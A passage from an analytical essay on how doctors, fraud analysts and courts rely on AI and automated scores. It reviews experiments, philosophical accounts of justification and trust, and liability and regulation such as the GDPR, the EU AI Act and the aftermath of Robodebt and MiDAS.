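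Xu and colleagues found that seeing the AI's prediction before or after deciding made no significant difference to final accuracy, but people who saw it first did worse when it was wrong. Among physicians who read the LLM's reasons, seeing the AI first also raised the share who never gave a right diagnosis in these cases by 19 percentage points. Deciding first seems to protect people from the AI's errors but also make them reject some of its correct advice. It is therefore more useful when the software is unreliable or its mistakes are dangerous, and less useful when the software is much more accurate than its users.

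Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians and the AI influenced each other. Physicians in the second group answered first and pasted their answers into the software along with the case. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where the AI went first. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's view, but it sometimes followed that view anyway.

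A physician who sees her own diagnosis on the AI's list may take it as confirmation, even though the AI partly copied it from her. Developers could prevent this by giving the model only the case, storing its analysis, and comparing it with the physician's answer afterwards. The physician would still benefit from deciding first, and her answer would not influence the AI's.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes not showing people the AI's answer. The doctor and the AI judge each case separately, and a fixed rule combines their judgements. If the doctor had seen the AI's answer and moved towards it, the rule would in effect count the AI twice. Keeping the judgements separate avoids this, and the paper reports that it makes the combined decisions more accurate. But a doctor who never sees the AI's answer cannot notice that it rests on a mistyped blood result, and she may find it hard to explain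 the combined decision to a patient.

### Sending only some cases to people

Under selective referral, which Rajpurkar proposes for X-rays, people judge only the cases where the software has low confidence. The retailer in the two fraud experiments already works this way. Its model scores each order from 0 to 1,000, automatically approves those below 500 (82.1% of orders), and rejects the 3.2% with the highest scores. Analysts review the orders in between, plus some that separate rules flag.

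This arrangement saves a great deal of work, but it improves accuracy only if people do better than the software on the cases they receive. Suppose a hospital's software is right in 90% of cases overall. It gives high-confidence answers in 80% of cases and is right in 96% of those, but it is right in only 66% of the rest. If the hospital accepts the high-confidence answers and doctors decide the other cases with 75% accuracy, overall accuracy rises to 91.8%. If doctors are right in only 60% of these difficult cases, overall accuracy falls to 88.8%, which is worse than using the software alone.

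Doctors may well also find it difficult to decide the cases that an automated system is uncertain about. The fraud analysts, who saw only uncertain orders, decided at best 62% of them correctly in the first experiment. A hospital should therefore measure its doctors' accuracy on the cases it plans to send them, because their average on all cases will overstate it.

Selective referral also means that no person checks the software's confident mistakes. At the hospital, 32 of every 1,000 patients would get a wrong answer that no doctor reviewed. Sending doctors a random sample of the confident cases would at least show how common these mistakes are.

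*Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement, in which the clinician judges every case and the software offers advice only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. Clinicians would then have fewer suggestions to check, and a larger share of those would be right. This works only if clinicians understand that the software gives no advice when its confidence is too low. A radiologist who thinks no advice means the software found nothing could miss more cancers, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did.

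### Assigning responsibility

Some employers hope that people will check automated answers more carefully if they know they are responsible for the result. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, using an online experiment with 96 Chinese physicians in four equal groups. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing examination, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could change their own.

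Before starting, three of the groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and prompts during the cases reinforced it. Physicians in one group had full responsibility, and those in another shared it equally with the developers. Physicians in the third, which the researchers call the dynamic group, saw reminders of responsibility when they and the AI disagreed. The last column shows the average gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

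| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| **No statement** | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| **Physician fully responsible** | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| **Responsibility shared equally** | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| **Reminder at disagreement** | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference, which is a reason to doubt that legal duties will make users better at catching errors. Reminders at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that responsibility was shared equally may have lowered accuracy, though chance could explain that result. Physicians told this were clearly overconfident or underconfident more often than those who had read no statement.

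The groups had been about equally accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than the others, but only the dynamic group ended up more accurate than the control group. Perhaps the reminder made physicians weigh the disagreement more carefully, while those who shared responsibility left more of the thinking to the AI. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible anyone felt. They also did not report separate results for right and wrong advice, so the reminder may have worked mainly by persuading physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected.

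The experiment had 24 physicians in each group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. None of them faced real blame for a mistake. Reminders could also become less effective after a few hundred cases. They cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because they appear only when the two disagree. In the experiment, physicians who agreed with the AI went straight to the next case. A hospital that used such reminders would still need someone to recheck a sample of the cases where the physician and the AI agreed.

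## When is it reasonable to believe an answer one cannot check?

Even with good safeguards, a radiologist cannot follow how an image classifier reached its answer, and a benefits officer often cannot see the data behind a score. Both still have to decide whether to believe the result. Philosophers treat this as a question of justification, which means having good enough grounds for a belief, regardless of whether it turns out to be true.

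### Reliability without understanding

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave an influential definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if, at that time, she does not know all the steps that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent her from ever knowing them. For example, a secret data-matching rule is opaque to a claimant only until the agency publishes it, while a classifier with millions of learned values is essentially opaque to everyone.

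In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two obstacles to checking a computation. A person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or may have access to every step but not enough time to check them all. If justification required checking every step, nobody could reasonably believe the result of any large computation.

They avoid that conclusion with a version of reliabilism, a theory of justification developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Their version, computational reliabilism, rests on this argument:

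1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. A computer program can be such a process.
3. People can find evidence that a program is reliable without following its steps.
4. People can therefore be justified in believing results whose steps they cannot follow.

The third premise needs the most support. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence: tests of the program against its specification and the real world, agreement between differently built models, the past successes and failures of the methods used, and expert judgement. They consider expert judgement weak on its own.

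Durán and Formanek wrote about scientific simulations, and Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They imagine software that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the software is reliable. They also argue that an explanation alone cannot justify the belief. A heat map, for example, comes from a second program, so a doctor needs a reason to think that it represents the classifier correctly. If her reason is that such maps have done well in tests, she is still depending on reliability.

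### Reliable for which cases, and known by whom?

The invented bank's software classified about 99% of payments correctly, but only about 8% of its flags were correct. An investigator who believes a flag is therefore using a process that is very reliable if we count all the software's answers but very unreliable if we count only its flags. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, and the theory gives no rule for choosing which type's reliability counts.

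One solution is to count only cases in which the software gave the same answer to similar data. That deals with the bank example, but someone still has to decide which cases are similar. For example, a classifier may be reliable for moles in general but unreliable for moles on dark skin.

Whether it is reasonable to believe an answer can also depend on where the software is used. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) suggests that some software is reliable only in certain places, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' judgement.

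The process may also include the user. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI, and ties reliability to a particular task. On this approach, the Swedish screening trial gives good grounds for believing a recall decision by a radiologist who used AI, but much weaker grounds for believing the software's score alone.

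Another objection to Goldman's theory is that it does not require the user to know that the process is reliable. A doctor who chose a diagnostic app at random and happened to pick an excellent one would be justified in believing its answers, which seems too generous. Durán and Formanek therefore require researchers to give reasons for thinking that their methods of testing a program are reliable. Those reasons may themselves need support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the need for further reasons ends.

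Individual users could rarely meet such a requirement, because one doctor sees too few patients to measure how well a sepsis model performs. It is reasonable for the hospital to hold the evidence and for the doctor to have good reason to think the hospital has examined it.

Durán also denies that high accuracy is enough to justify believing an answer. He discusses a classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Using about 1,850 ID photographs, they reached an AUC of 0.95. When they retrained the classifier with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán argues that nobody would be justified in believing that a man is a criminal from the classifier's output, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the classifier ignores.

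This example is awkward for Durán's own theory, which defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time. If the classifier had stayed as accurate on new faces from anywhere, a reliabilist would seem bound to accept its answers. A better objection is that nobody had good reason to expect it to stay that accurate. The two sets of photographs may have differed in some way the researchers missed, like the rulers in the skin clinic's pictures. Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold for a larger and more varied set of faces.

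### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

A doctor who has good evidence that her software is more accurate than she is must still decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has argued that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons rather than add to them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether this view, called preemptionism, should extend to AI.

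The main argument for setting your own reasons aside and accepting an authority's verdict is based on track records. If the authority is right more often than you are, weighing your own reasons alongside its verdict will sometimes lead you to disagree with it, and you will usually be wrong when you do. You will therefore be right most often if you set your own reasons aside.

The hospital doctor whose software was right in 90% of cases rejected so many of its right answers that she would have done better to accept every answer it gave. If she had rejected only a few of the right answers, and still rejected half of the wrong ones, she would have been right more often than the software. Software's better track record is therefore a reason to accept all its answers only when the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones well enough to do better by rejecting some.

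Lange raises three objections to preemptionism. The authority may have overlooked something the user knows. The user's community may have taught her to trust the wrong authority. And she gives up her own reasons, perhaps without getting any in return. He thinks AI makes all three worse, because it shows no hesitation and often gives no reasons a person could examine.

He proposes treating the AI's answer as one strong reason among others. Users would defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but hold back if the case falls outside the area in which the system was validated, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system probably did not consider. For example, a radiologist may know that the patient has felt a lump that doesn't show on the X-ray.

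Lange's approach is closer to preemptionism than it first appears, since a user who notices none of these signs accepts the answer. Noticing them also takes skill. Lange predicts that his approach will keep experts engaged and so protect their skills. But the Polish endoscopists were free to ignore their software's marks, and their detection without the software may still have declined.

Lange concludes that few current AI systems deserve this default deference. The closest are narrow medical imaging tools that have been through rigorous clinical testing and let clinicians question odd results.

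### Can software be an expert or a witness?

Whether software can be an authority depends on how we define authority. Some philosophers say an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would probably exclude a sepsis score. Others require only that it be in a much better position than you to find the truth. Lange favours the second kind of definition because people already use some AI systems as authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea that AI can have genuine expertise, and with it the suggestion that people have a duty to rely on a highly accurate system.

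A similar dispute concerns testimony, the philosophers' term for learning something because somebody tells you. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* explains that the usual definition requires a speaker who intends to communicate, and that present AI systems probably have no such intentions. If so, the fraud score is more like a thermometer reading than a witness's statement.

A careful user should ask different questions about an instrument and a witness. With a thermometer, she should ask whether someone has tested it under similar conditions. With a witness, she should also ask whether he is honest, what he saw and whether he has a motive to lie. With an LLM, it is safer to ask how often such answers have been right, and to put questions about honesty to the company that sells the model. Because an LLM answers in sentences, users may be inclined to question it like a witness, but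 its replies come from the same process as the answer they are checking.

Some philosophers make a similar distinction between reliance and trust. They hold that trusting someone means expecting goodwill or a sense of obligation from them, so a trusted person who lets you down has betrayed you. They conclude that you can rely on software but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it, because a machine that fails can only disappoint you, as a shelf does when it collapses.

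The claim is persuasive for that rich sense of trust, but many writers on AI use the word more narrowly. Lange, for example, discusses epistemic trust, which software can merit because it depends only on a system's ability to provide reliable information. The richer kind still applies to the people behind the software. A hospital, rather than its sepsis model, betrays its doctors if it hides the model's poor test results from them.

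### A 95% score and one person

Suppose 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. A camera records how many took part but doesn't show their faces. Prosecutors pick one of the 100 at random and charge him. The probability that he took part is 95%, yet most people think a court should not convict him on this evidence. The same court might convict on the testimony of an eyewitness who is right only 90% of the time, although relying on such witnesses would produce twice as many wrongful convictions per 100. Philosophers and lawyers call this the proof paradox.

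Courts have faced real versions of this problem. Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, describes a Massachusetts woman who had to swerve into a parked car in 1941 to avoid a bus. She could not identify the bus, but it probably belonged to the only company that ran a regular line on that street. A civil claim is supposed to need only a probability above 50%. The courts still ruled against her, and the state's highest court said that favourable "mathematical" chances were not enough.

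Enoch, Spectre and Fisher explain the reluctance with a comparison in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Before you hear the result, you can be almost certain that the ticket has lost, but you do not know it. Once you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even if the chance of a misprint leaves you with the same one-in-a-million doubt. This is because the newspaper would probably have printed your number if your ticket had won, whereas the odds would have been the same.

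They call a belief sensitive if you would most probably not have held it had it been false. This is unrelated to the sensitivity of a medical test, so "counterfactual sensitivity" is a clearer name. A belief in the prisoner's guilt based on the numbers in the yard is not sensitive, because the court would have found those numbers just as persuasive if he had been one of the five who were innocent. An eyewitness would probably have given different evidence in that case.

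Whether it is reasonable to believe a fraud score depends partly on whether the score would have been different had the claimant been honest. If an agency calculates a 95% probability of fraud from a claimant's age, tenancy and number of children, it would have calculated the same probability had she been honest. If the score depends on a payslip that she forged, it would probably have been lower. Answers based on medical images usually meet this condition, because a tumour helps to produce the pale patch on a mammogram.

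Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. In one, courts convict only when they know the accused is guilty. In the other, courts may convict without knowledge but convict fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they regard the opposite choice as a kind of fetishism. They return to this charge in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*.

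Enoch and colleagues object to statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives. Suppose 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten have bought tickets. If courts convicted people on that figure alone, a man deciding whether to buy a ticket would face conviction either way, so the law would give him no reason to buy one. Similarly, a claimant whose score depends on her age and family size cannot lower it by reporting her income honestly. But where incentives don't matter or other benefits outweigh them, they see no practical reason to treat statistical evidence as inferior.

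Smith rejects counterfactual sensitivity as the explanation. He imagines a witness with a private grudge who would have blamed the same bus company no matter who owned the bus. Her evidence isn't sensitive, but a court that knows nothing of the grudge can properly rely on it. He also imagines 100 people carrying televisions out of a shop during a riot, 99 of them thieves. One of the thieves, Joe, stole his on impulse and would otherwise have left with nothing, so the evidence against him is sensitive. Yet a court should not convict him on the 99% figure. The court also cannot tell whether the evidence is sensitive without first knowing whether Joe is guilty.

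Smith instead requires what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if it would take more explanation for the conclusion to be false than for it to be true. If an eyewitness names Joe but he is innocent, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied or mistook him for someone else. If Joe is the one honest customer among the 100, no such explanation is needed. A score based on a claimant's age and tenancy would not give normic support either, because people expect a 95% score to be wrong for one person in 20.

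DNA evidence is a problem for this account. Suppose the police search a database and find one man whose profile matches a sample from the crime scene, but they have no other evidence against him. A coincidental match may be extremely unlikely, but if it happened it would need no special explanation. Smith's standard would therefore block a conviction, although some courts have convicted on little more than such a match. He acknowledges this conflict, and that he has not shown why normic support should matter in law.

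People who favour acting on probability can argue that a court will imprison more innocent people if it rejects evidence that is wrong once in a million cases but accepts witnesses who are wrong once in ten. This argument is strong when the probability is well established, as it is assumed to be in the prisoners example. It is much weaker for fraud scores, because an agency often bases its "95%" on the decisions of past investigators, who may have been wrong in the same way as the score.

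### Why a biopsy and a verdict need different grounds

In the Swedish trial, about 30% of the women whom radiologists recalled had cancer. Few people would say it was wrong to recall the others, but it would be deeply unjust for a court to convict people on a 30% probability of guilt. Part of the difference is that missing a cancer, which can kill, is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy, which is unpleasant.

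The two decisions also have different purposes and consequences. A doctor who refers a woman for a biopsy need not believe that she has cancer, only that the chance is high enough to be worth checking. The woman can refuse, the test is for her benefit, and its result will usually correct a false alarm. A finding of guilt states that a person did something wrong, is meant to end the inquiry, and brings blame and punishment. Enoch and colleagues make a related distinction in reply to the point that people accept statistics in medical diagnosis. They say that statistics can make an action reasonable without giving anyone knowledge.

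People can be justified in believing an answer and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once because waiting could be dangerous, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the algorithm and put safety first, but they weigh the risks differently.

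The same distinction applies within fraud work. A score of 87 may be a good reason to ask a claimant for bank statements, even if most people with that score are honest, but it is a poor reason to stop his payments before he replies, as Britain's tax authority did with child benefit. Stopping payments does much of the harm that a finding of fraud would do. An agency that wants to act on weak evidence should choose steps that do little harm to an innocent person and are likely to reveal whether there was fraud.

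### Being believed

A claimant with a high fraud score will usually say she is honest, and a patient may insist she is ill when the software has cleared her. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for when a listener gives someone less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. Fricker counts this as a form of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things.

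It can be fair to give a denial little weight, because guilty people deny accusations too. Suppose a claimant's score correctly implies a 95% probability of fraud, or odds of 19 to 1. If all honest claimants and 90% of fraudulent ones would deny it, her denial lowers the probability only to about 94%. Suppose instead that she names an employer, who confirms her dates of work. If 80% of honest claimants and only 4% of fraudulent ones could provide such confirmation, the original odds fall to 0.95 to 1, and the probability of fraud to about 49%.

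So the injustice is often that officials don't ask the person, or don't check what the person says. Angela Lipps had bank records that placed her in Tennessee, but they could not help her until somebody looked at them. Someone who doesn't know what the software got wrong can offer only a bare denial, the kind of statement officials have most reason to discount.

Prejudice can also affect both an automated answer and a doctor's decision to believe it. If doctors have often dismissed complaints from a group of patients, software trained on the resulting records may give those patients lower risk scores. A doctor who already doubts such a patient may take the low score as independent confirmation, even though it partly reflects her colleagues' doubts.

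Officials and doctors discounted people's accounts long before they had software scores, so removing the software would not make them listen. In one of the Dutch experiments, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. A well-designed score can even support someone whom others have ignored, as the corrected American health algorithm did for Black patients in a simulation.

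Bias can be easier to find in software than in an individual officer, because researchers can run thousands of cases through the same model and compare groups. An officer may see too few cases for anyone to prove a pattern. But a biased score can discredit people in every office that uses it, not just those who see one prejudiced officer.

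## Who is answerable when an automated answer is wrong?

If an agency wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud, she may want her money back, an explanation, or the dismissal of whoever was at fault, and she may get none of these. The officer can say he relied on the software, the agency can say it relied on the vendor, and the vendor can say it only supplied a tool. An accountability gap exists when a wrong answer causes harm and nobody can fairly, or in practice, be held responsible for it. Philosophers have mostly asked whether it would be fair to blame anyone, while lawyers have mostly asked who has to pay.

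### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that nobody may be to blame in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control it and knows enough about how it will behave.
2. The makers and operators of an ordinary machine usually meet this condition, because its behaviour follows from its design and their instructions.
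3. A learning machine acquires some of its rules from data and may go on changing them while in use.
4. Neither its makers nor its operators can therefore fully predict or control it.
5. For some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The argument does not cover every automated answer. Its third premise fits image classifiers and LLMs better than it fits Robodebt's averaging rule, which produced false debts that were easy to predict.

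Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that there are several responsibility gaps, with different causes and remedies.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Someone who deserves blame | A well-tested classifier misses a tumour that a careful radiologist also misses |
| **Moral accountability** | Someone who can explain the decision to the person affected | An officer cannot say why a claim scored 87 |
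| **Public accountability** | An official who can explain the system to citizens | A minister does not know how the vendor's model works |
| **Active responsibility** | People who see it as their job to prevent harm | Developers and hospital staff each assume the other is checking for errors |

An apology or a payment may close one of these gaps and leave the others open. For example, a hospital could compensate a patient in full even if no one could tell her what went wrong.

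Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that people blame somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part built to buckle in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. A radiologist who signs 200 reports a day could easily become a moral crumple zone, because each report carries her name but doesn't identify the people who chose the software's threshold.

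Many critics reply that there is no gap, because people chose to build and use the system. Daniel Tigard reaches the same conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) by arguing that our practices of holding one another responsible can adapt to new technology.

The reply is stronger if we separate predicting a particular error from predicting how often errors will happen. The invented bank knows that its software will wrongly flag about 9,990 of every million payments, even though it cannot tell which honest customers will be affected. It can therefore decide in advance who will take their calls and how quickly it will release their money. A hospital that never measured its software's error rate cannot excuse itself by saying the errors were unforeseeable, because it could have measured the rate.

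Knowing its classifier's error rate does not make a bank blameworthy for each mistake. A health service may be right to offer a vaccine that is known to injure a few people, and many countries compensate those people without looking for someone to blame. The same approach would work for a well-tested classifier. So the critics have a good case that somebody should always explain the mistake and compensate the person harmed, but their case that somebody always deserves blame is weaker.

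### Doctors who follow the software and doctors who overrule it

English negligence law requires doctors to take reasonable care. Under the Bolam test, a doctor has done so if a responsible body of medical opinion would support her actions. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement concluding that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without special legislation (Society for Computers & Law, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

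The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. A doctor who follows a tool's wrong advice is at risk if she did not understand the tool or did not properly oversee its output. If it was reasonable to rely on the tool, she was not negligent. The law then accepts a culpability gap, in which the patient's claim against her fails even though the wrong advice caused injury.

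A doctor can also face a claim for rejecting correct advice. The Taskforce says, for example, that a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours might be negligent if there was no logical reason to avoid it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that better average accuracy cannot by itself create a duty to use a tool. It proposes that this duty should depend on whether the doctor's institution has endorsed the tool and whether the tool meets minimum standards of transparency.

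Sánchez notes that a clinician may therefore be liable whichever way she errs. This is fair in principle, since the court should judge her choice by what she knew at the time, but hindsight may count against her. A log showing that the software marked a tumour she dismissed will look damning, even if she correctly dismissed dozens of similar marks that week.

A patient must also prove that the negligence caused her injury. Suppose a clinic negligently failed to use AI support for breast screening and missed a woman's cancer. In the Swedish trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If AI support catches every cancer that radiologists find without it, it also catches about a quarter of those they miss (6.7 ÷ 26.2). English courts require a probability above 50%, so on these figures alone every woman in her position would lose, although about one in four would have had an earlier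 diagnosis with AI support. An expert could provide better evidence by running the software on her stored images, but this requires the right version, and Clyde & Co warn that it may be hard to reproduce what proper use of an AI tool would have shown.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that Sánchez cites. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has received referrals about misuse of AI. AI may turn out to have played no part in the events behind the negligence claims, and those claims may settle before a court says anything about the software.

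Canadian doctors have rarely asked for advice about AI, though more often than the shortage of court cases might suggest. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* counted 46 such requests over two years at an organisation that serves about 95% of the country's practising physicians.

### Hospitals and software makers

An injured patient in England can usually claim against the hospital instead of the doctor. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The trust has a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. It can try to recover any compensation it pays from the developer, which is easier if the purchase contract provides for it.

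A breach of this duty still requires that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, expect that courts in England and Wales would hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects, even though the software contributes to the decision. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, gives a similar warning, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. Elish's worry remains even where a trust pays the compensation, because the doctor may still face disciplinary proceedings and damage to her reputation.

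A patient can also sue under product liability law, which requires her to show that a product was defective and injured her, but not that anyone was careless. Capsticks' *AI Arriving* contrasts this with a negligence claim, in which both sides may need costly experts to work out how an opaque system reached its answer. Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and was written for physical goods. Clyde & Co think it may cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI but not a chatbot that a doctor consults. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product.

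The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Under the new directive, courts can order a maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively hard to prove, they can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the patient has shown that this is likely.

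A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a wrong answer alone will not prove a defect. The Norwegian mammography software missed about 11% of cancers even at the lowest of the three thresholds, and nobody can reasonably expect it to catch every cancer. A patient would have a stronger case if the software missed far more cancers than its maker had stated, either overall or in people with darker skin.

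The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. A patient harmed by a sepsis model's error may therefore be able to claim compensation under it, but a man whose benefits an agency wrongly stopped generally cannot.

### What people harmed by fraud systems received

People wrongly accused through Michigan's MiDAS had to sue, and their cases lasted more than a decade. In 2022 the state's highest court ruled that they could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Gilman reports that one class action ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024. Another, for people who had to repay money before the agency resolved their appeals, led to a $55 million settlement that was still awaiting approval in April 2025.

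Four claimants also sued the companies behind MiDAS and several state officials. One company settled for $120,000 and another for $60,000, small sums compared with the $47 million the system had cost. The courts dismissed the officials from the case.

In Australia, a settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021 gave Robodebt's victims A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. Victims reopened the case after the royal commission revealed how much officials knew about the scheme's legal problems. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

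The commission also referred people to other bodies. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not impose penalties on those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

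The Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare scandal, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and led a new government from January 2022. The data protection authority fined the tax authorities, but the fine moved public money from one part of the state to another. Victims were promised payments of €30,000, but Gilman reports long delays in paying them. She also reports that more than 1,600 children of affected families had gone into foster care.

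Taxpayers paid nearly all of this money, and the individuals and companies that built, bought or defended the systems paid little. Investigators in all three countries could establish what had gone wrong and, in Australia, who had ignored the warnings, so the systems' opacity does not explain who paid. These were mostly failures to hold the people responsible to account.

### When a score counts as a decision

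Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some protection before harm is done. It gives them the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the person consents, if a contract requires the decision, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Benefit agencies would normally rely on the last exception.

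An organisation might avoid Article 22 by having a person give the final approval. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), considered a version of this arrangement in the case of SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. The company told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

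The German court that referred the case saw that she could be left with no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU held that the score itself is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the result rests on this factual finding, and people subject to such a decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic.

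The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score. If officers stop payments on 98% of claims with a red banner, the banner probably counts as the decision, whoever signs the letter. This is less clear at 60%. To show that its staff really decide, an agency would need figures on how often they reject flags, which would also help reveal overreliance.

According to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, Article 22 of the GDPR currently prohibits significant decisions made solely by automated means, with limited exceptions, and the European Commission has proposed loosening it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the member states dropped the change. Article 22 remains in force for now. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy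 concerns*.

Britain has moved in the direction the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means if they tell the people affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so much will depend on how courts interpret that phrase. HMRC, for instance, could have argued that its staff were meaningfully involved when they suspended child benefit on little more than a travel match.

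### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how developers design software and how organisations use it, and its main duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

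Article 14's demand for awareness is modest, and the article does not specify what share of wrong answers an overseer should catch. The physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on LLMs presumably knew that the models make mistakes, but flawed advice still misled them.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include most medical AI. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make their high-risk systems comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design stays the same.

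The Act treats benefit claimants and bank customers differently. In an example published by the European Commission, software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler counts as high-risk. The handler makes the decision, but the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension. For banks, Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the rules on credit scoring exclude software whose main purpose is to detect fraud. No matching exclusion covers software that assesses risk in life and health insurance, according to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*. These readings draw on guidelines that are still a draft and will not be binding, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

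A false alarm can cut a bank customer off from her money, so the difference is hard to justify by the harm alone. The better argument is that banks have to act within seconds to stop a theft and can usually reverse a mistaken block.

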